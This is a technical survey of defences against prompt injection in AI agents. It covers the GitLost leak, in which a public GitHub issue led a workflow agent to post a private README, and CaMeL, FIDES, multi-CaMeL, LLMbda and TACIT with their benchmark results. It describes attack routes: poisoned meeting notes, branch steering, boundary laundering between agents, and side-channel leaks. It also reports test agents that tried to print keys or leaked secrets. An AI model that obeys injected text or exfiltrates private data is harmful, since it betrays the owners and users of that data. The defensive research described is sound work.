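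The workflow met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. In May 2025, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described an earlier attack that used the same combination against agents using GitHub's MCP server. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had found the attack, which also began with a public issue and exposed private information. The agent in that case could publish through pull requests. Agentic Workflows moved the power to publish into a separate job, but that job posted what the agent asked it to, much as Alice writes whatever Bob requests in Miller's example.

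Noma treated GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that Noma's researchers also believed no code change could fix it. Expert Insights blamed the configuration more, describing an "over-permissioned workflow" and a safeguard that an attacker could bypass with careful wording. GitHub's guidance already recommended least privilege.

There is a good case that this particular workflow was misconfigured. The token that GitHub Actions issues to a job normally covers only the job's own repository, so access to other private repositories suggests that somebody granted it deliberately. An agent that answers public issues rarely needs such access, and without it the agent would have had no private file to leak. Noma is right that no patch can make a model immune to prompt injection, but ordinary software can restrict what the model reads and where its output goes.

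Still, the workflow's author made an easy mistake. Read access, a public trigger and permission to comment are each reasonable settings, but combining them is dangerous. The compiler's documented checks look for invalid settings, write permissions and known weaknesses. They do not check whether an agent can publish to people who aren't allowed to see what it can read.

### GitHub's filters for authors and repositories

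Noma informed GitHub of its findings before publishing them, according to Expert Insights. The Next Web reported at the time that GitHub had not documented the problem and that there was no code fix. But GitHub had already promised relevant controls in its March article, including rules based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of the person who wrote an item.

By May, GitHub's security documentation described a filter based on who wrote the content. When the agent requests an issue or comment, the gateway checks the content's trust level and withholds anything below a set threshold. In public repositories, the gateway by default admits only content from owners, members and collaborators. Maintainers can also block particular users, and trusted reviewers can admit a single item with an approval label.

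Under that default, the gateway should withhold a stranger's issue. The GitLost workflow may have run before the default existed, used a lower trust level or received the issue by another route. The filter was documented in May, so it cannot have been GitHub's reaction to the publicity in July.

The filter suits agents that work for a project's own members. It helps less with an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports, because the maintainer has to lower the trust level for the agent to do anything useful. The limit on repositories matters more for such an agent. The policy that sets the trust level also sets this limit, in a field that accepts "all", "public" or a list of names. A policy restricted to public repositories should have kept the private README away from the agent, even if the agent had followed every instruction in the issue.

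### Why the form of an output does not settle whether to publish it

The GitLost comment was a permitted type of output, and it went to the issue the workflow was supposed to answer. A README can fit within the length limit and contain no links or passwords, so a comment that reproduces one can satisfy all seven properties in the specification and still disclose a private document.

More careful text filtering would not solve this problem. The same paragraph could be the opening of a public project's README or a confidential description of an unreleased product. Software that checks only the words cannot reliably distinguish the two, because the difference depends on where the paragraph came from and who will be able to read it. Secret scanning works better because a token is sensitive wherever it appears, and the software is given its exact value in advance.

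The threat-detection model can process meaning, so it may detect that a comment looks like an internal document. But it works only from the stored requests, code changes and prompt, without access to the live repositories. Unless those materials show where a passage came from, the model can't reliably identify its source. A human reviewer who sees only the finished comment has the same difficulty.

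A maintainer can avoid the question by tightly limiting what the agent can output. Suppose an issue-sorting agent may only choose one label from a fixed list of eight, or none. Each run then has nine possible results, which can carry at most about 3.2 bits of information (log₂ 9). An attacker would need many runs to extract a page of text through labels, but could fit the whole page in a single comment. The agent can no longer explain its choice or ask the reporter for details, but that may be acceptable for simple sorting.

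If an agent has to write freely, the remaining options are to restrict what it reads or to track what it has read. GitHub's repository setting restricts reading by excluding private material from the start. An agent that must both use private material and write publicly needs software that records the source of each piece of data and checks it before publication, as the research system CaMeL does.

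## CaMeL: tracking the origin of data while the agent's program runs

The GitLost comment went out because no software in the workflow tracked which repository its text had come from. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, records the origin of every value an agent handles. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, a model also plans the whole task before any software opens an email or a file, so text from a stranger cannot add steps to the plan.

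### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, which the privileged model can refer to without reading their contents.

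In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from a document, it calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address. A prompt injection in the document can make that answer wrong but cannot add a line to the program.

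The division also has a privacy benefit, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Extracting a fact is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model would then receive the request but none of the user's files.

Separating the models does not protect the values that pass between them. If the quarantined model returns the wrong address, a correct program will send a document to the wrong person. The CaMeL paper identified this gap in Willison's design and closed it by having the interpreter label each value with its sources and the people who may read it. The paper calls these labels capabilities, but they only describe data, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense grants access to something.

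A value computed from two others inherits the sources of both, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. For a value *z* computed from *x* and *y*,

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that receives the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

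### One request, line by line

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. A simplified program for this request has five lines:

```
1  notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
2  address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
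3  title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
4  document = fetch_file(title)
5  send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose that three people can open and edit the notes: the user, Bob and a guest from another company. Only the user and Bob can open the document. The interpreter then builds up these labels:

| Line | Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
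| 1 | notes | Notes file | User, Bob, guest |
| 2 | address | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, guest |
| 3 | title | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, guest |
| 4 | document | Document file, and the sources of its title | User, Bob |

Line 5 calls a tool that sends data out, so its policy matters most. Suppose the policy allows an email if the address came from the user or a trusted contact list, or if the recipient already has permission to read everything in the message. Here the address came from the notes, which the guest can edit, so only the second condition can apply. Bob has permission to read the document, so the tool sends the email.

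Now suppose the guest has altered the notes so that the quarantined model returns the guest's address on line 2. The answer has the right form and the same label as before, and lines 3 and 4 run normally. On line 5 the interpreter finds that the guest is not permitted to read the document, so it refuses the call before anything leaves the system. A system with two models but no labels would have sent the guest the document.

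The policy can also block a legitimate request. Bob may have asked for the document because he cannot open it. In that case the user is the only permitted reader, so the interpreter refuses to send the file even though the notes contain Bob's real address. It cannot confirm that the address is Bob's, because the guest could have written it. The user can approve the email or type the address into the request, which makes the user the source of the address.

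### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. It means that the agent makes only the tool calls that its program provides for, and that the program depends only on trusted information. In simplified notation,

*p* = *P*(*u*, *e*)

where *p* is the program, *P* the privileged model, *u* the user's request, and *e* the tool descriptions and other trusted information. The text that tools return is not an input to *P*. That text can still affect the values in the program and which of its branches run. GitHub's agent, by contrast, reads an issue first and then decides what to request, so an injection can choose among all the outputs that the maintainer has enabled.

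CaMeL's second guarantee is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call. This guarantee depends on accurate labels for incoming data, an interpreter that passes the labels on correctly, and policies that match their writers' intent. For example, if a file's sharing settings are wrong, its list of readers will be wrong too.

Both guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique of the system from a business point of view, Tallam and Miller (2025) object that an attacker can persuade an employee to paste harmful text into a request. They propose screening requests for suspicious links and phrases. This might catch careless attempts, but it relies on recognizing harmful text, which CaMeL was designed to avoid.

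### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates four working environments, each with its own tools and data. In the banking environment, for instance, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill from a file, while an attacker wants it to send money elsewhere. The benchmark places the attacker's text in data that the agent will read during the task. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases:

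| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

A later version has 14 attacker goals for Workspace and 949 cases in total. Ordinary code checks whether the user and the attacker achieved their goals, mostly by comparing the simulated data before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might mislead it too.

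AgentDojo measures the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they quote its published figures for GPT-4o. They compare these with results for an undefended agent from their own tests.

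| Measure | Undefended agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent under normal conditions. Under attack it completed slightly more, because the injections that hijacked the undefended agent also disrupted its work. Providers charge for models by the token, a unit of text, and CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The median task used 3,643 input tokens but the mean was 13,463, so a minority of tasks were very expensive.

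In a later test, CaMeL was just as secure but completed fewer ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Some of AgentDojo's test cases are faulty. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found cases where the attacker's text overwrites information the task needs, such as the amount of a bill, so no agent could succeed. Other cases count an agent as failing if it does the job but also sends an extra message. Correcting such faults raised an undefended agent's score under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

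The benchmark's standard attacks are also weak by now. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of the test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a model rewrites after seeing which attempts succeed. One filter that had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini let 28% of the adapted ones through. Some defences held up, especially those that restrict an agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text. CaMeL also restricts actions, and its main guarantee, which does not depend on how an attacker words an injection, is a better reason for confidence than a score of zero on fixed attacks.

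### Policies and refused requests

Someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires users to think about such policies. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. They recommend a dedicated rule language, such as Rego, with shared modules for common rules like keeping files within the company. A dedicated language would make the rules easier to test, but people would still have to decide who may receive which data.

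CaMeL's policies account for much of its drop in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With the policies off, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks. With them on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Many banking tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, such as a bill, which the policies treat as untrusted.

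With the policies off, one of 240 completed attack runs succeeded with GPT-5.2 and four of 382 with MiMo-v2.5. With them on, none of 588 did. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from separating the two models. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that an ordinary program for the task would not contain. A company cannot assume that its attackers will resemble the benchmark's, and the policies matter more against an attacker who only has to change a value, as the guest did with Bob's address.

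When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask the user to approve it. This recovers some of the lost tasks, but people who get many requests start approving them without reading them. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of checks to reduce the number of requests. Reading open data would need only a basic check of its source, changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data, and irreversible or external actions would need full checks and stronger approval. They did not test this scheme on CaMeL.

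Garby and colleagues tried another solution in their agent, Randori. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, its planning model can mark which of that data a task may use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The marking relies on the planning model's judgement instead of a person's approval, so a planner that marks too much can let harmful data past the checks.

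### Wrong values in a correct program

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from the attacks it tries to stop. A label can record that a payment instruction came from a file, but not whether the instruction is genuine. If the user has let the file's contents determine the payment, software that tracks sources can only block all such payments or allow them all.

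Smaller deceptions can also pass. The guest could change the document's name instead of Bob's address, so that Bob gets a different file he is allowed to read. The policy on line 5 would permit this. An email can also contain text that makes the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. Tallam and Miller worry about summaries that repeat an attacker's instruction to a human reader, who may then follow it. They propose checking the agent's answers with another model, but that model can also make mistakes.

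Untrusted text can also influence which part of a program runs. If the program has one branch for urgent messages and another for the rest, a sender can trigger the first by making a message sound urgent. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. It does not break control-flow integrity, because the privileged model wrote both branches, but the guarantee weakens as a program allows for more possibilities. Garby and colleagues saw an extreme case in a banking task that required CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file could select any of them, and attacks succeeded when the policies were off.

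Foerster and colleagues met the same problem on a larger scale when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model cannot look at the screen, so it has to plan for cookie notices, failed clicks and unexpected pages. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still redirect it with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Policies help less here than with email, because the same click may close a notice or open a malicious site.

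FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but plans one step at a time. It hides a tool's result from the planning model only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. A quarantined model can then answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence, so a policy can allow it where it would reject free text. With policies on, the researchers counted no successful attacks on AgentDojo, after excluding three cases that the benchmark misjudged. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the environment, while an ordinary agent without policies completed 70% to 99%.

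### When several agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarized the answer and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a prompt injection. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their programs, but the coordinator's message to the notification agent included the summary, and with it the injection. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

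Each agent had followed its own rules, but the record of where the text came from was lost when the text passed from one agent to the next. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data in named variables with their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read that data. In the applicant example, the notification agent would get a plain instruction to send some content to a recipient, and the summary would arrive through the data channel.

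The researchers tested the three arrangements with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among several agents. For each model and arrangement, the table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
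| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Boundary laundering was rare in this test, but it accounted for every attack that got past the individually protected agents. An attacker who knew how the agents were connected could try to cause it.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so it could not add a step when a tool's result called for one, as an ordinary agent could. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these steps, so the loss may continue to shrink. These figures exclude the effect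 of data policies, which Peters-Gill and colleagues left off throughout.

### Leaks through side effects and a stricter language

A program can reveal a secret without passing it to a tool. If it fetches a public web page once for every unit of a confidential number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks through errors that occur only when a secret has a certain value, and through the time a program takes. They suggest limiting such loops, combining repeated requests into one, and making successful and failed steps look alike from outside. CaMeL also has a stricter mode in which it blocks actions, or asks the user, inside a loop whose length depends on a secret.

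Garby and colleagues found two further gaps in CaMeL's code. First, the interpreter updates a variable's label only when a line changes the variable. If a secret condition causes the program to skip that line, the label stays the same, although the unchanged value now reveals something about the secret. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and whether an attempt fails can depend on secret data. One failure reveals very little, but repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL censors the error messages between attempts, which reduces the leak but does not provably close it. Multi-CaMeL shares the first gap but avoids the second because it does not retry.

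Mistakes like these are hard to rule out in a language as flexible as Python, even in restricted form. Tallam and Miller therefore proposed replacing it with a small language designed for security. Loops would have a fixed maximum length, conditions would be simple and explicit, and programs could not inspect or rewrite themselves. The labels would be part of the language's types, so software could reject some unsafe programs before they ran, as the later system TACIT does. They also wanted a computer-checked proof that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs except through approved channels, but they did not build the language or produce the proof.

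Garby and colleagues have since supplied much of this with LLMbda, a small language in which every value carries a label. A proof assistant has checked their proof that secrets cannot influence public results, except for what an observer learns when a program fails to finish. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during a task. The guarantee still relies on people to label the data sources correctly and put checks in the tools that need them.

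Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which keeps CaMeL's Python and adds a check before the program runs. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible steps and tests the map against rules about order, for example that an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule that a ticket must eventually be closed. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT prompts the privileged model to correct it and includes a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check can reject safe programs.

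## TACIT: checking the agent's code before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it, so it can refuse a line after earlier lines have already run. TACIT, a research system from EPFL, does most of its checking before the program runs. Its agent writes short programs in the programming language Scala instead of calling tools directly. A compiler rejects the whole program if any line uses a file, network connection or other resource that the program has no right to use.

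Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that neither allowlists nor approval requests control where information goes. An agent may have permission to read a private file and to contact the cloud service that runs its language model. Any reasonable sandbox would allow each action, but together they can send the file to the company that operates the service. TACIT's designers therefore treat the agent's own model as a possible attacker.

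### Types, capture sets and pure functions

A type in a program describes a kind of value, such as `Int` for whole numbers or `String` for text. Before a Scala program runs, the compiler checks that its types are used consistently, and it rejects a program that passes text to a function requiring a number. The compiler checks only the code, so the result holds for every input the program may receive.

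Functions also have types. A function that counts the letters in a text has the type `String -> Int`, because it takes text and returns a number. In most languages, the type does not show whether the function does anything else, such as sending the text to a website. Programmers call this extra action a side effect.

Capture checking, an optional part of Scala, adds this information. It relies on capabilities in Hardy's sense, which are unforgeable references that grant the use of a resource. One capability may stand for a file and another for the right to print. The compiler works out a capture set for every value, including every function. This set lists the capabilities that the value might use. A function that writes text to a file called `log` has the type `String ->{log} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. The capture set can be larger than necessary but not smaller,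 so it includes `log` even if the function writes to the file only in some cases.

A function with an empty capture set is pure. It can compute a result from its input but cannot write a file, contact a website or print. In simplified notation, a function with capture set *C* fits in a place that allows the set *D* only if

*C* ⊆ *D*

If the program requires a pure function, *D* is empty, so *C* must be empty too. Capture sets describe what a piece of code can do, unlike CaMeL's labels, which describe data.

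### Comparing classified contracts

In the main example from Odersky and colleagues, a user asks an agent to compare some contracts and summarize the changes. The text of the contracts must not reach the agent's cloud model or alter what the agent does. The agent can read a document database and write to one output file. It also has a tool that finds the differences between two texts, and a separate language model for writing summaries. This model has no tools and no memory of earlier requests.

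The database returns each contract in a wrapper with the type `Classified[Text]`. The agent's program can store the wrapper and pass it around, but cannot take the text out. A simplified program for two versions of one contract has six lines:

```
1  before  = docs.get("contract-2025")
2  after   = docs.get("contract-2026")
3  pair    = before.aggregate(after)
4  changes = pair.map((a, b) => diff(a, b))
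5  summary = changes.map(text => summarize(text))
6  out.writeClassified(summary)
```

Line 3 puts both contracts into a single wrapper. The `map` on line 4 applies a function to the wrapped texts and wraps the result again. Line 5 does the same with the summarizing model, and line 6 saves the wrapped summary in a protected file. The wrapper also has a `reveal` method that returns the plain text, but it requires an access permission that the agent does not have. A user with the right clearance could have it.

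This is Willison's two-model design, except that a compiler, rather than CaMeL's interpreter, keeps the protected text away from the planning model. A prompt injection in a contract could distort the summary but not add a seventh line to the agent's code.

### One accepted line and one rejected line

The wrapper's protection comes from the rule that `map` accepts only pure functions. Suppose `secret` is a wrapped text, and the agent submits each of these lines:

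```
secret.map(text => text.trim.toUpperCase)    accepted
secret.map(text => println(text))            rejected
```

The accepted line removes spaces from the ends of the text and puts the rest in capitals. Its function uses only the text, so its capture set is empty. The rejected line prints the text, which would normally let the cloud model see it. Printing requires a capability, here called `io`, so the function has the type `String ->{io} Unit`. The set {io} is not a subset of the empty set, so the compiler rejects the line. The error message gives the type found and the type required, which helps the agent correct the line.

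The rejected line is shortened from one in a test run where an agent tried to print a GitHub key. Another agent tried to save protected security recommendations to a file from inside `map`. That file was in the secrets folder, so the agent may have been doing its job, but the compiler still rejected the code because the function had captured the file. The compiler accepts code that transforms the text inside `map` and then passes the wrapped result to `writeClassified`, as line 6 of the contract program does.

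The compiler rejects code that would print the wrapped text, even if the text is just "hello", so it does not need to recognize a secret or judge the agent's intent. GitHub's secret scanner, by contrast, has to find a credential in finished output and can miss a disguised one.

This protection works only if the language prevents the agent's code from forging a capability or hiding one from the compiler, and requires a capability for every action that matters for safety. If a program could open a network connection without one, a function with an empty capture set could still leak the contract.

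### File access that ends with a block

Scala programs group lines into blocks, and TACIT uses these to limit how long an agent can use a resource. A program that needs files calls `requestFileSystem`, names a folder and supplies a block of code. The library creates a capability for that folder, and only the code in the block can use it.

An agent could try to keep its file access after the block ends by having the block return a function that reads a file later. The compiler rejects this code because it cannot give the function a valid type. The type would have to list the file capability in its capture set, but that capability has no meaning outside the block. In one test run, an agent mistakenly returned a list of file references for later use, and the compiler rejected the code for the same reason. A program can still return ordinary text it has read from an unprotected file.

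Network connections and external commands work the same way, so an agent that needs a website for one step does not automatically keep the connection for the next.

### Safe mode

Full Scala has features that would defeat these checks. A type cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, so an agent could cast a file-writing function to the type of a pure one. Reflection lets a running program look up parts of itself by name, which the compiler cannot check. *Safe Mode*, Scala's official description of a restricted form of the language, explains that experienced programmers sometimes need such features but that unreviewed code should not have them.

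Safe mode forbids unchecked casts, reflection, annotations that switch off checks, and a library module of deliberately unsafe operations. It also requires capture checking throughout. A program can use a shared library only if the library was compiled in safe mode or a programmer has marked it as safe.

The marking is useful because some safe libraries use forbidden features internally. A library might save earlier results to avoid repeating work, which changes stored data in a way the compiler does not track. Another example is a mail library that shows the user each message and asks for confirmation before sending it. An agent could then send mail only through this library, so a person would approve every message. But the compiler does not verify the marking, so a programmer who marks a faulty library as safe creates a security gap for every agent that uses it.

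Errors need separate treatment because they can leak information. If a function fails only when a password begins with a certain letter, the failure reveals that letter. Almost any operation can fail, for instance by dividing by zero or running out of memory, so tracking every possible error in the types would be impractical. TACIT instead catches errors while the program runs and turns them into ordinary values, which can stay inside the wrapper.

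The first public versions of TACIT checked the agent's code without the compiler's safe mode. In March 2026, lampepfl's *TACIT*, the guide that the EPFL group published with its code, described a separate program that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns. This search is weaker than a compiler check because it has to anticipate every way of writing a forbidden operation. Glama's *TACIT*, a directory entry that reproduces a later edition of the guide, lists compiler enforcement as a setting that works alongside the search.

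### Two print channels

The agent's user presumably wants to read the contract summary, but the cloud model must not see it. TACIT therefore sends everything a program prints to both the agent's conversation and a private channel for the user. Ordinary values look the same in both. If a program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the full text while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

This also works for follow-up requests. If the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can write a program that counts its characters inside `map` and prints the result. The user sees the number, and the agent again sees only asterisks. The file access from the earlier request has ended, but the summary is still available in its wrapper.

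Odersky and colleagues contrast this with CaMeL, whose labels are lost once a value enters a model's conversation as plain text. TACIT never puts the protected text in the conversation. The drawback is that the agent cannot read its own results, so the user has to notice if the summary covers the wrong contract.

### Checks before and during a run

The compiler can check only what follows from the program's text. Many programs build a file path or web address as they run, so TACIT has to check those values when the program uses them.

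| What TACIT checks | When | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Types, capture sets and forbidden features | Before the run | No part of the program runs |
| Whether a capability can leave its block | Before the run | No part of the program runs |
| Whether a file is inside the requested folder | During the run | The program gets an error instead of the file |
| Whether a command is on the requested list | During the run | The command does not start |
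| Whether a network host is on the requested list | During the run | The connection does not open |

A failed check during the run does not undo earlier steps. If a program changes one file and then tries to open another outside its folder, the first change stays in place.

The agent's program also names the folder, commands and hosts in each request. These lists show what the program will use and stop it from accidentally going further, but an agent under an attacker's influence could request more. The later guide that Glama reproduces therefore describes outer limits set by the operator. A program can use a file, command or host only if both its own request and the outer limit allow it. The outer limit for files defaults to the folder where TACIT was started, while hosts have no outer limit unless the operator sets one.

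The missing default for hosts became more serious when TACIT gained new network functions. An agent can now log in to a website by sending a wrapped password it never sees, and can send a wrapped document to an outside service that returns a wrapped answer. These functions are useful, but they let protected text leave the computer. An operator who uses them should set the list of hosts, because otherwise the agent's program determines where the text may go.

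### Components that must work correctly

TACIT's guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the cloud model. But it depends on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library of tools, the software that runs the compiled program, and the local model that handles protected text, if there is one. The compiler treats a request to the local model as pure, although the request may go to another program or computer. Whoever sets up TACIT has to make sure that this model does not store the text or pass it on.

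The library is small, about 1,000 lines, but the compiler is large and its relevant parts are new. Scala's introduction to capture checking describes the feature as "highly experimental and unstable". There are computer-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees. *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026), a conference talk announcement, mentions exercises in which people used advanced AI models to find exploits against TACIT.

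TACIT connects to existing coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which have their own tools for files, commands and web pages. An agent that still has those tools can read a secret without going through TACIT, so lampepfl recommends disabling them.

Someone also has to mark the right files as classified. The newer version protects common locations for keys and passwords by default, but it cannot detect that a particular README describes an unreleased product. An unmarked file reaches the agent as ordinary text, and the compiler will let the agent send it anywhere the program has access.

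### Tests with planted secrets

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They ran every test with the secrets in the wrapper and again with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

Twelve of the tasks were legitimate. Some were routine, such as listing the functions of a web application, and others required protected material, such as summarizing an incident report or removing names from employee reviews. The researchers paired each task with each of ten prompt injections, which made 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker, so there was no injection. The user asked for secrets directly in five of these and claimed an authority that would justify the request in the other six. Each model ran all 131 trials in each mode.

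| Trials | Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Sonnet 4.6, plain text | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate task with an injection (120) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Malicious request (11) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| All (131) | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |

Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The overall percentages make MiniMax look safer than it was because most trials were injections. It usually resisted those, but it leaked secrets in eight of the 11 malicious requests.

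Sonnet resisted every injection even without protection, so for that model the wrapper made a difference only when the user was the attacker. The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The attacks were meant to persuade a model to reveal secrets, which the wrapper makes impossible if the compiler and library work. None tested the compiler or library for flaws, so the scores are little evidence of how well TACIT would withstand an attacker who looked for them.

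The wrapper did not reduce the number of legitimate tasks completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper came partly from their setup. Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user after detecting an injection.

### Results on AgentDojo

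The researchers also adapted TACIT to AgentDojo, the benchmark used for CaMeL, and ran it with two models. Across about 1,900 trials, one attack succeeded. In that trial, the user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and an injected review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo found the other hotel's name in the answer and counted the attack as a success.

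Odersky and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the benchmark's scoring, since hotel reviews are public and the user may read them. Their view is reasonable, because the agent took no wrong action. But the attacker's recommendation still reached the user, which is the kind of indirect influence that worried Tallam and Miller.

The paper describes TACIT's task completion as comparable to CaMeL's. The figures support this for some environments only:

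| Environment | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL | o4-mini, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

With o4-mini, TACIT completed about 29 percentage points fewer tasks than CaMeL in Workspace and 21 points fewer in Slack. Part of the gap may be because emails, files and messages in these two environments come wrapped, so the agent has to work on them without seeing them. CaMeL scored very low in one Travel test, an outlier that favors TACIT.

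The adapted version may also have applied the purity rule less strictly than the contract example. According to its instructions to the agent, side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests that some tools with outside effects counted as pure. Paying a bill from a file, for example, would require running such a tool inside `map`, because the amount is inside the wrapper. If these tools did count as pure, the protection in those tasks came mostly from keeping the injected text away from the planning model.

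### The cost of writing typed programs

An agent that has to write valid Scala could become worse at its job, since models have seen little code that uses capture checking. The researchers tested this on two more benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service conversations for an airline and a shop, with scores averaged over ten runs. In SWE-bench Lite, it has to fix 300 real software problems.

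| Test | Model | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
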